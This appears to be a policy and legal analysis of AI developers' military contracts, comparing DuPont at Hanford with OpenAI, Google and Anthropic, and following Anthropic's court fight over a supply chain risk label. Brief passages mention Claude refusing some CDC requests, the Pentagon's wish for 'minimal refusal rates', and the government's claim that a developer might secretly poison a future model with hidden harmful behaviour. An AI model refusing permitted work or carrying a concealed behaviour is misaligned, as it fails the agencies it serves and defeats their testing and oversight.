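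DuPont hesitated to take the contract. According to OSTI's *DuPont Company*, a US Department of Energy history, its engineers spent a week reviewing the research in Chicago and concluded that, even on favourable assumptions, regular production by 1945 was unlikely. The company also worried about the hazards. In a passage of his memoirs reproduced by the blog Isegoria, Groves recalled that separating the plutonium might release radioactive and highly toxic fumes. When DuPont's directors met to consider the contract, they found papers face down on the table and were told not to look at them. The company's president, Walter Carpenter, recommended the work but warned them that it could be hazardous.

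DuPont agreed, but Atomic Archive's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* records its insistence that it was doing so only because the War Department and President Franklin Roosevelt considered the work so important. The main terms were:

- The government would pay all of DuPont's costs, plus a fee of one dollar.
- The government would indemnify DuPont against any losses or liabilities.
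- The government would own any patents.
- DuPont would have what the Department of Energy's history calls "complete control" of the plutonium work, with the Chicago laboratory in a subordinate role.

The company refused a profit because critics had called it a "merchant of death" after the First World War. The government paid its one-dollar fee soon after Japan's defeat, before the contract had run its full term, and the company returned 33 cents at the request of government auditors. Isegoria's *Ever-present in our thinking was the sad example* quotes Groves's account of the repayment.

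**The spare capacity.** Hanford's first production reactor, the B Reactor, was a 1,200-ton block of graphite with 2,004 aluminium tubes running through it (Department of Energy, 2020). Workers loaded uranium fuel into the tubes, and water flowed through them to remove the heat. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, which can split other atoms. The reaction continues only if enough neutrons reach more uranium before something else absorbs them.

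The Chicago physicists calculated how much fuel this would take, and DuPont's engineers insisted on room for more. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, some scientists complained that the company was being too cautious.

The reactor started up in September 1944 and began to shut itself down within hours. The reaction produced xenon-135, which absorbs neutrons very strongly, and the gas built up until the reaction stopped. The xenon then decayed, so the reaction could begin again and produce more of it. The physicists had not predicted this because they had taken their measurements at almost zero power, where very little xenon forms.

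Operators responded by loading more tubes. S. George Bankoff, who worked on the project, writes in *Notes on Hanford Reactor Start-Up* (2004) that this became a race, because extra fuel strengthened the reaction but the reaction also produced more xenon. By his account, the original calculation called for about 1,500 loaded tubes, but the reactor did not run steadily until about 1,950 were loaded, which left only about 50 to spare. Without the additional tubes, the reactor could not have run as built, and its thick shielding would have made it very hard to alter.

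Participants' recollections of who deserves the credit differ from popular accounts, which often describe a victory of engineers over physicists. Bankoff credits Hood Worthington, the head of DuPont's design team, with requiring a one-third margin as normal chemical engineering practice. George Graves, a DuPont engineer whose colleagues praised him in a poem for demanding "stuff to spare", said that he and his superior, Crawford Greenewalt, had insisted on a 10% margin. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *George Graves's Interview*, he called part of the legend "mythology". The same museum's *George Graves* page reports that the physicist John Wheeler, who was working with DuPont's team, urged the company to add the tubes.

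The two figures for the margin may be compatible. Graves said that Chicago requested extra tubes late in the design and that DuPont then added its 10%. If Chicago's final figure was about 1,820 tubes, another 10% would give roughly the 2,004 that DuPont built, which is about a third more than 1,500. No account confirms the 1,820 figure, but in every account DuPont wanted a margin and had enough influence to get one.

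### What the margin shows about a contractor's influence

DuPont gained this influence without having the final say over the project. The government decided whether to make plutonium and what to do with it, and DuPont had to follow Chicago's official data on the physics. DuPont's chief engineer once announced that he would accept no more design changes, which Graves called "a position you can take but you can't hold." When the physicists produced another change, DuPont made it because the plant might not have worked otherwise.

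DuPont could still add a margin of its own because it had negotiated control of the engineering before it signed. It could ask for a lot because Groves believed no other company could do the job. The government also covered all costs, so the extra tubes did not reduce DuPont's profits. A developer working for a fixed price would pay for its own precautions, which can be expensive, as OpenAI's monitoring system was.

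The case also suggests that an indemnity does not always make a contractor careless. DuPont had almost nothing to gain or lose financially, yet it was more cautious than some of the scientists. Its professional habits and its reputation probably mattered more. But people remember this margin because it turned out to be necessary, so the case is weak evidence of how careful contractors usually are.

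A more important limit to the comparison is that the spare tubes protected the government's own objective, a working reactor. They did not protect people living near Hanford or restrict what the government could do with the plutonium. A modern developer could use similar influence to insist on better testing or monitoring, since a military customer also wants reliable models, but persuading the customer to give up a use it wants is much harder.

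DuPont's other source of influence was its freedom to leave. In September 1945 it asked Groves to find another operator for Hanford, and it stuck to its decision to withdraw the next year despite a personal plea from the secretary of war. General Electric took over. When the government approached DuPont in 1950 about new reactors at Savannah River, in South Carolina, the company again asked for full responsibility for design, construction and early operation. It also wanted a letter from President Harry Truman confirming that national security required the project. Time's *How to Make a Buck* reported that the fee was again one dollar. DuPont operated the site until 1989.

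### Why today's developers are different

DuPont built Hanford with public money for a single customer, whereas today's developers built their models largely with private money for civilian customers and began selling to the military later. OpenAI is a useful comparison because it has published some of the terms of its military work.

| | DuPont at Hanford | OpenAI and the Department of War |
|---|---|---|
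| Source of development money | Government | Mainly private |
| Main customers | Government | Civilians and businesses |
| Payment | Costs plus one dollar | Up to $200 million for a two-year prototype project |
| Control of the product | Government owned the plant and patents | OpenAI runs the model on a cloud service |
| Protection from liability | Full indemnity | Not public |

These differences weaken the government's control over the product. If OpenAI stopped supplying the Department, it would keep its models and its other customers, and the government would be left with nothing comparable to the Hanford plant. A military contract also does not cover the civilian version of a model, which may be just as dangerous.

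On the other hand, each developer is easier to replace than DuPont was. In May 2026 the Department announced agreements with eight companies to put their technology on classified networks. In a July letter to the defence secretary, Senator Elizabeth Warren suggested that the Department was using its deals with other suppliers to press Anthropic to drop its limits on military use (Warren, 2026). A firm that wants to set conditions has less bargaining power when its competitors will work without them.

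### A product that keeps changing

Acceptance makes sense for a helicopter because pilots will fly the same helicopter that officials inspect. But a model that a developer runs on its own service can change the week after officials approve it. Testing is also slow compared with development, so a product may be out of date by the time it passes. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the Pentagon approved an OpenAI product for unclassified work in August 2026 only after months of security testing.

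The government could freeze the version it has tested. Commanders would know what they were getting, but they would keep flaws that the developer had already fixed for everyone else. After the Fable 5 bypass, for example, Anthropic had a new filter within three weeks. A military customer with a frozen version would have had to choose between running the flawed model and repeating its tests.

Alternatively, officials could review only major updates. The White House memorandum described earlier takes roughly this approach for national security systems, since it requires the government's approval for material changes. People will disagree about which changes are material. A developer might see a stricter filter as a routine repair, while an officer whose requests the model has started to refuse might see it as a loss of capability.

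The developer also has to keep warning the military while its model is in use, because a developer that runs a model for thousands of customers keeps discovering new problems, and the military may need to hear about them quickly. A bipartisan Senate bill would direct the defence secretary to create reporting requirements for large AI contractors whose models are in use (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). The military also has to tell the developer how it uses the model, because a developer cannot warn about the dangers of a use it does not know about. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know whether the company's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed Iranian schoolchildren when he was asked about it, according to *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026).

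The contractor role can therefore fit a supplier that keeps updating its product, but only if approval and warning become continuous. The supplier is then more like a company that operates a plant for the government than one that sells it a helicopter. It also has more everyday influence than the word "contractor" suggests.

### OpenAI's agreement with the Department of War

OpenAI reached its agreement for classified work in late February 2026, as negotiations between the Department of War and Anthropic were collapsing. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines" against using the company's technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The contract nevertheless allows the Department to use the model "for all lawful purposes".

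OpenAI says it can hold both positions because it relies on more than contract terms. It runs the model only in the cloud, so the Department cannot install it directly on a weapon. It keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, the filters and other technical controls around the model, which it can update. Its own security-cleared staff help oversee the work. If the government broke the terms, OpenAI could end the contract.

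The published contract wording on autonomous weapons is narrower than the red line. It forbids using the model to direct autonomous weapons independently only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Warren points out that no law prohibits the Department from using lethal autonomous weapons, and that its main policy calls only for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

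OpenAI replies that autonomous weapons would need a model running on the device itself, which its cloud-only arrangement rules out. That restriction is an obstacle for a drone that loses its connection, but less of one for a system that stays connected and receives its targets from a model elsewhere.

The company also says that its limits would still apply if the law changed, because the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today. The published extract supports this claim by giving a date for the Department's directive on autonomous weapons. But other parts refer only to "applicable" laws and directives, which a court could read as including later changes.

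**Surveillance.** The original wording prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information and listed laws that the Department would follow. Critics quickly pointed out that US agencies can still lawfully buy personal data from commercial brokers, and that using a model to analyse enough of it could amount to mass surveillance, as Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology explained in Fortune's *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026).

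On March 2, OpenAI and the Department amended their deal to ban intentional use of the system for domestic surveillance, including through commercially acquired data. OpenAI also said that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a new agreement. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the original deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

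The addition closes much of the gap and goes beyond what the law requires, but it still depends on intention. A former Pentagon official told The Intercept (2026) that this qualification was a "get out of jail free card", because the Department could describe the monitoring of Americans as an accidental result of some other task. Brad Carson, a former Army under secretary who co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, doubted that the contract excluded the intelligence agencies.

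**Refusals.** OpenAI's control over its safety stack may be its strongest protection, because a model that refuses a request can stop a forbidden use before lawyers get involved. The Department tried to limit these refusals. In one version of the contract, it asked for a model with "minimal refusal rates", according to documents that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit (Biddle, 2026, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*).

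It is disputed whether OpenAI ever agreed to this. The company says that the document was an early draft, that it rejected the wording, and that the final contract does not contain it. The Department also calls the document a draft. But The Intercept had requested only final documents, and none of those it received was marked as a draft. A government lawyer also confirmed that this was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. Either way, the documents show that the Department wanted a say over how often the model refuses, which is a decision about acceptable risk.

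OpenAI's arrangement therefore makes it partly a state contractor and partly an independent authority. The government decides which lawful tasks to pursue, but the company keeps a technical means of refusing some of them. The effectiveness of that check depends on whether OpenAI would refuse an important customer, and the Department's exclusion of Anthropic gives every developer a reason not to.

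### Other developers' agreements

Google accepted a role closer to that of a pure contractor. Its April 2026 agreement permits "any lawful government purpose" and gives the company no "right to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. Google says it still opposes domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that the company was relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

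Under the reasoning in *Boyle*, Google's terms could give it better legal protection than OpenAI's terms give OpenAI. If officials ask Google to loosen a particular safety setting and Google warns them of the danger, the government has plainly made the choice. OpenAI has kept more control, so it also bears more of the responsibility if its safeguards fail.

Much less is known about the other agreements. The Department describes the deals it announced in May as allowing "lawful operational use", but by July it had not given Congress the contract terms. Warren asked whether all eight companies had accepted the same wording, and whether any had received terms the Department refused to offer Anthropic. The documents released to The Intercept do not answer her questions. The government blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's amended contract. The Google and xAI documents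 contain no such section, though Biddle notes that The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' classified-network contracts.

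## The dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War

Anthropic refused the "any lawful use" clause that OpenAI and Google accepted. In early 2026 the government responded by trying to cut the company off from all federal work and from every firm that supplies the military. Anthropic sued in two courts under two laws. It won one case and lost the other, for which it has requested a rehearing.

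### From contract to exclusion

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Department of War began using a special version, Claude Gov, in March 2025. It gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after vetting the company for 18 months, and in July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

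The usage policy for the military was looser than the public one. It allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic could not see what the Department asked the model to do and had no technical means of enforcing these limits, so it relied entirely on the contract.

In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing a new deployment on the Department's general AI platform. The Department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction, and the company agreed to drop most of them but not those two. On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth made the Department's position a general rule by telling officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

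Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the company's refusal in emails to the Department. He wrote that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. On surveillance, he argued that AI enabled things that "existing law was not written to address", and that the model might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He said Anthropic based both limits on its understanding of its models and was not questioning the Department's expertise in military operations.

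That explanation fits autonomous weapons better than surveillance. A developer has good evidence of how often its model makes mistakes, but it has no special knowledge of whether the law permits too much surveillance. Anthropic also gave a moral reason, telling the court that removing the limits would contradict its deeply held values.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he said that the Department had other suppliers, which would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial mobilisation, to force the company to supply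 Claude without the limits.

Amodei refused publicly on February 26. He accepted that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" provide what the Department wanted. He had already offered several times to help it move to another supplier.

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Donald Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Department of War and others six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later, Hegseth posted that the Department would designate the company a supply chain risk and that no firm doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts.

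Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3, and Anthropic received the letter on March 4. That morning Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had been negotiating for the Department, emailed Amodei about the draft contract, saying "we are very close here". On March 5 the Department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and extended the ban to defence contracts.

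### The Department's reasons

Michael set out the case against Anthropic in a four-page memorandum dated March 2. He described an AI model as a black box whose supplier could disable it or change its behaviour during a military operation. In his view, several things had turned a manageable business disagreement into a threat to national security:

- Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law.
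- It wanted a role in approving operational decisions.
- It used private negotiations to gain publicity and became increasingly hostile in the press.
- Its leaders questioned how the military had used Claude during an operation.

The second complaint referred to a meeting in December 2025. Michael later told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said the Department would need to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the limits. If he described the meeting accurately, he had good reason to object, because a commander under attack may not have time to call a supplier.

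The operation in the final complaint was apparently the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an account of the later appeal ruling by the news site Bot Mutiny, cites media reports that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir, a defence software company, about Claude's role. Michael wrote that the episode made him doubt whether Anthropic would keep its software running. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Department before the designation that the company did not object to this use of Claude. The government's evidence did not show whether the executive had asked about ethics, law or Claude's ability to do the job.

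The technical part of Michael's case was weaker. Anthropic gave unrebutted evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it is running on the Department's systems. Anthropic must train a new model to change the behaviour, and the Department and its cloud suppliers test that model before using it. On March 17 Michael told the court that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. A week later he submitted another statement that discussed only the risk from updates. The government's lawyers then argued that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version.

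Testers cannot check every possible response, so any developer might be able to hide a harmful behaviour from them. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and said the difference was that it no longer trusted Anthropic.

The government's other actions make more sense if officials valued Anthropic's models but would not accept its limits than if they feared sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to force Anthropic to supply the military, which would be odd if he thought its product was dangerous. In April, White House officials discussed working with the company on Mythos, its new model for cybersecurity, and news reports said that the National Security Agency had begun deploying it. A disagreement over limits would be a good reason for the Department to change suppliers, but it is not evidence that Anthropic would tamper with a military system.

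### The two laws

The Department had relied on two laws that let it exclude suppliers it considers a supply chain risk. Congress passed the first, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, in 2010 because it worried that global supply chains exposed military computer systems to attack. It covers national security systems, such as those the military uses for intelligence, command or weapons. The second, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and defines the risk more broadly.

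Congress gave the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, the exclusive power to review exclusions under the 2018 law. Anthropic therefore had to file two cases, which it did on March 9. One went to the D.C. Circuit, and Judge Rita Lin heard the other in a federal trial court in California.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
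| Disputed verb in the definition | "Subvert" | "Manipulate" |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Interim decision | March 26: Lin blocked the government's measures | April 8: the court left the exclusion in force |
| Main decision | August 27: Lin set the designation aside | September 25: the court upheld the exclusion, 2–1 |

In its interim decision, the D.C. Circuit weighed the financial harm to one company against the danger of judges managing how the Department obtained AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Lin's interim order restored the situation that existed before February 27 but did not require the Department to use Claude. So from April, other agencies could use Anthropic's models, while the 2018 law still kept them out of the Department's systems.

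### What counts as a supply chain risk

Michael had argued that Anthropic's restrictive terms would give the company "an operational veto", and that this met the definition in § 3252, which covers the risk that an adversary may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or otherwise subvert it. Lin disagreed, concluding that Congress was concerned with covert acts and hacking, whereas Anthropic had stated its limits openly during months of negotiations.

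Lin found no evidence that the company had tried to interfere with a military operation or planned to. She wrote that a supplier does not become a potential adversary by asking probing questions or stubbornly insisting on contract terms. If it did, the secretary could apply the label to any firm he found difficult, and the law would hardly limit him.

The Department replied that declining to buy Claude would not be enough to solve the problem, because a contractor might build Claude into its own product. This is a practical difficulty with general-purpose models, which can end up in many other companies' software. But Michael's memorandum had not mentioned this difficulty, and Lin pointed out that ordinary purchasing rules already let the government restrict subcontractors.

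Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that her ruling gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential AI supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. His objection is stronger against a supplier that can interfere with its product than against one that can only sue for breach of contract.

For the D.C. Circuit majority, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, read the 2018 law much more broadly. In their reading, a supply chain risk exists if "any person" could "manipulate" how a product is built or runs and so stop it from working. "Any person" can include a friendly American supplier, and a developer shapes what its model does each time it trains a new version. If that training could prevent the Department from using the model as it wishes, the risk exists even if the developer means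 well.

The majority accepted that Anthropic had good intentions, but considered them irrelevant because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." This reading has a practical logic, since a soldier whose software refuses an urgent request is in the same difficulty whether a saboteur or a conscientious engineer caused the refusal.

In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Lin saw no sign that the company had acted maliciously or even negligently, and under her reading of § 3252 such an episode is not a supply chain risk. It could be evidence of one under the majority's reading of the 2018 law, because a developer's safeguards had stopped a government agency from doing its work.

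The two courts also disagreed about future models. Lin thought the Department could protect itself by testing each new version and deciding when to deploy it. The D.C. Circuit majority replied that the Department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber." Rejecting updates would also mean giving up improvements.

At the hearing in May, both judges in the majority emphasised how unpredictable AI models are. Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But competitors' models are also black boxes, so unpredictability cannot explain why the Department excluded Anthropic and kept its competitors. The majority's case for treating Anthropic differently therefore depends on the company's refusal to accept the clause.

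In her dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued that the 2018 law did not cover Anthropic's conduct. The law's definition lists "manipulate" alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so she reasoned that "manipulate" should have a similar meaning and cover only intentionally subversive and deceptive acts. In her view, Congress had not meant to punish "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes.

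Henderson also warned that, under the majority's reading, the company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk a similar designation.

In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling even though Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

The words "any person" support the majority on who can pose a risk, since Congress could have written "an adversary", as it did in the earlier law. Henderson has the better argument about what that person must do to pose one, because if "manipulate" covered any change that limited what a product could do, Congress would have had little reason to mention sabotage or malicious functions separately.

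The majority's reading could also apply to suppliers that accept the Department's terms. OpenAI agreed to "all lawful purposes" but kept the right to update the filters around its model, which gives it more technical control over military use than Anthropic had. A future secretary could describe that control as a way to deny the model's function. OpenAI could reasonably reply that it had accepted the clause, but the majority's definition would not clearly protect the company.

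### Whether the government punished Anthropic for its speech

The First Amendment prohibits the government from punishing people for protected speech. To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in such speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary speaker, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could then win by proving that it would have responded the same way without the speech. The dispute therefore depended on whether the government would have done so if Anthropic had refused the clause without saying anything in public.

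Lin concluded that the government would not have taken the same measures if Anthropic had not disagreed publicly. Hegseth announced them one day after Amodei's public refusal, accusing the company of "a master class in arrogance" and condemning its rhetoric. Michael had listed its behaviour in the press as one reason the risk had grown. Anthropic's two limits had been in place for two years, but Lin found no mention of a supply chain risk in the government's records from before the disagreement became public.

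The government's lawyers also hurt its case by arguing that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude in future models, whatever the contract said. Lin inferred that accepting the clause would not have been enough for Anthropic to avoid the measures, which made it harder for the government to blame them on Anthropic's refusal.

The government pointed out that Amodei had campaigned for AI safety for years without punishment, and that the measures came only after he refused its terms. It also argued that officials would not have kept negotiating if they had wanted to punish the company for speaking. Lin thought the officials had continued to negotiate privately while making a public example of Anthropic.

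The D.C. Circuit majority agreed that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety was protected speech, but held that the Department had excluded the company for refusing a term the Department considered essential, not for favouring more regulation of AI.

The courts disagreed partly because they considered different speech. The majority focused on Anthropic's support for regulation, while Lin focused on its public criticism of the Department's contract demands. An official might tolerate years of general advocacy and still punish a company for publicising a particular dispute.

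The government's measures also varied widely in scope. Anthropic's refusal to permit autonomous weapons cannot easily explain why a housing agency had to stop using Claude, or why military suppliers could not use it for unrelated work. The evidence of retaliation is therefore strong for Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on commercial activity. It is less clear for the exclusion from the Department's own systems, because a customer might replace a supplier that rejected an essential term. But Michael's memorandum shows that Anthropic's public statements influenced the Department's assessment, and it is uncertain whether the Department would have excluded the company for its refusal alone.

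Courts give the government more freedom to respond to speech when it acts as an employer or customer than when it regulates the public. Lin decided that this more lenient approach did not apply, because the government had gone far beyond ending a contract. She added that the government would have lost even under that approach, since it had not shown that such broad measures were needed to protect national security. At the July hearing she asked the government's lawyer whether the government could cancel a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, and the lawyer would not answer yes or no.

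### Notice and procedure

Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic its constitutional right to due process. The measures damaged the company's reputation and took away its right to compete for federal work, so unless the matter was urgent, officials should have explained their reasons and let it respond before acting. Anthropic learned the factual basis for the designation only after it sued. An earlier exchange could have corrected the Department's belief that the company could interfere with a running model.

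The Department had also broken the rules for designations under § 3252. The secretary must explain to Congress which less intrusive measures he considered and why they would not work. Hegseth told the committees that none was reasonably available, but gave no explanation. The Department's regulations require a risk assessment from its under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote the assessment instead, while he was negotiating the disputed contract, and finished it one business day after Hegseth announced the designation.

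Michael's double role gave him a conflict of interest like that of a developer testing its own model. An official who wants a concession from a supplier has a reason to find that the supplier's refusal poses a high risk.

The D.C. Circuit majority was much more forgiving about the procedure under the 2018 law. It held that the Department could give notice after the exclusion because it needed to act quickly. It also found any error harmless, because the Department sent Anthropic its supporting materials on March 19, the company replied, and Hegseth refused on June 3 to change his mind. But Hegseth had announced in February that his decision was "final", and Anthropic might have had a better chance of persuading him before then.

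The majority also did not require the Department to examine narrower solutions in detail. It accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" instead of investigating every contractor's possible uses of Claude. That saves time when a threat is urgent, but it weakens one of the main protections for a supplier whose product is safe for most purposes.

### What has happened since the rulings

Lin ordered the government to stop enforcing the measures before her, although she rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. The D.C. Circuit left the exclusion under the 2018 law in place. It said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of § 3252, so the two rulings can both be correct as interpretations of different laws, but they are harder to reconcile on speech and due process.

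On October 13 Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), it argued that the majority had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motives. It also said the decision conflicted with earlier cases and with Lin's ruling, and that the Department had skipped the notice Congress required.

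Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports that former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request. Anthropic had already attracted 15 outside briefs, including one from employees of its rivals OpenAI and Google, while the Department had attracted only one, from Thayer, according to the D.C. Circuit's September opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The briefs show how widely the case worried other people, but their number does not determine the ruling.

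The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case. Morse pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings favouring the executive branch. These cases show that the court is willing to intervene, but not how often it declines to.

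### What the rulings mean for a supplier's limits

Both courts left the Department free to choose another supplier. Lin said so expressly, and her order does not prevent the government from lawfully ending its contracts with Anthropic. A supplier therefore has no right to keep a military customer that rejects its terms. Neither court ordered Anthropic to provide Claude without its limits, so a developer can still keep such limits if it is willing to lose the business.

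The rulings differ on how much business a supplier may lose. Under Lin's decision, the government can buy from a competitor, but it cannot use § 3252 to label a supplier an adversary for openly insisting on the supplier's own terms, or try to destroy the supplier's other business for criticising officials. Under the D.C. Circuit's decision, the Department can use the 2018 law to remove the supplier's product from its own systems and from contractors' work on those systems.

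Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Department-related clients by 50–100%, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Its agreement with the Department alone was worth at most $200 million over two years. The government replied that the company's revenue had grown in the spring, but Lin gave this little weight because she had blocked most of the measures by then. Anthropic had an incentive to give a high estimate, but even a much smaller loss could deter a developer that might have been willing to give up one contract.

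The courts did not decide whether Anthropic's limits were wise, whether Claude was reliable enough to control weapons, or whether the law should allow the government to use AI for mass surveillance. Hegseth's "any lawful use" instruction remains the Department's contracting policy, and neither court held that he must accept a supplier's exceptions.

The rulings also do not settle who may decide how much catastrophic risk a frontier model can carry. The D.C. Circuit accepted the secretary's judgement about risks to the Department's own systems, but it did not give him authority over what a developer trains or releases to the public. Lin did not give Anthropic that authority either. Even if Anthropic wins a rehearing, it will not gain the right to ignore an order like the one from the Commerce Department that led it to withdraw Fable 5 in June.

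## The argument for deferring to elected government

People who think Anthropic should have accepted the "any lawful use" clause usually give one of two reasons. Some say that elected officials, not company executives, have the right to decide about war and public danger. Others say that no state will let a private company control something as powerful as advanced AI, whatever anyone's rights are. Many people believe both, but the two arguments support deference to different parts of the government.

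### The argument from legitimacy

In a March 2026 interview, Palmer Luckey, who founded the defence company Anduril, said that anyone who wants defence companies to go "beyond the law" in choosing whom to work with is asking for a "corporatocracy" (Angelo, 2026, *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong*). Anduril sells to the military, so Luckey has an interest in a system that rewards compliant suppliers.

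The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank close to the Trump administration, made a similar case in its court brief supporting the Department of War. AFPI's chief legal affairs officer said in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case* (O'Neill, 2026) that a company cannot market itself to the military as indispensable and then decide when the country may use its technology.

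The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People whom voters can remove should make the decisions about using force and about serious danger to the public.
2. Voters can remove elected officials, and through them the officials they appoint, but cannot remove a company's executives.
3. A supplier that can veto a lawful military use of its product is making one of these decisions.
4. Therefore, a supplier should not hold such a veto.

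Few people would dispute the first premise when the decision is whether to go to war. An opinion article in The Washington Times (2026) points out that elected leaders and the civilians they appoint bear the political responsibility for using force. If a war goes badly, voters can punish them.

The argument for deferring to elected government is less convincing for domestic surveillance, because it depends on voters remaining free to remove their leaders. A government that can track journalists, critics and opposition candidates may become harder to remove. Anyone who cares about accountability to voters therefore has a reason to want limits on surveillance that the government of the day cannot lift by itself. Constitutions and courts usually provide these limits, and the need for them does not show that a company should set them.

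The second premise is true of executives. Anthropic's board might dismiss Dario Amodei, but voters cannot. It is only partly true of officials. Pete Hegseth was appointed, and President Trump cannot run for another term, although voters can still punish his party. Voters also need to know what officials have decided, and by July the Department had not shown even Congress the terms of its new AI contracts. Still, weak accountability is better than none, and Congress can demand answers from a secretary of war or cut his budget.

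### Is refusing to sell a veto?

Most of the disagreement concerns the third premise. AFPI's lawyer, Thayer, accepts that a company may "criticize the government and decline its business", but objects to one becoming embedded in military systems while keeping a veto over lawful operations. Anthropic's supporters reply that it never had such a veto. According to a court brief described by the Society for the Rule of Law, Anthropic may configure its products as it likes for lawful uses, and the Department is equally free to refuse them.

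Whether a company's refusal works as a veto depends largely on whether the government can find another supplier. Luckey's example is Project Maven, a programme to analyse drone footage with AI. Google pulled out in 2018 after thousands of employees protested. Luckey said that letting companies withdraw like this would give Silicon Valley executives more power over foreign policy than the president. But the military continued the programme with other contractors.

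Anthropic had more influence at the start of 2026, because Claude was then the only frontier model available for classified work. Refusing in the middle of an operation would have come close to a veto, but declining to renew a contract would not have, if the military had several months to switch suppliers.

Luckey has a better argument about interpretation. In a post on X that Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment* reproduces, he asks what counts as "autonomous" or "defensive", and whether a system may defend an asset during an offensive action. Somebody has to answer such questions, and if the company does, it gains continuing influence over operations, which goes well beyond declining a sale.

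This is a strong reason not to let a supplier decide what its own terms mean, but a weaker reason to reject all limits, because laws and military directives are often just as vague. A contract could let the Department's interpretation stand until a court decides otherwise.

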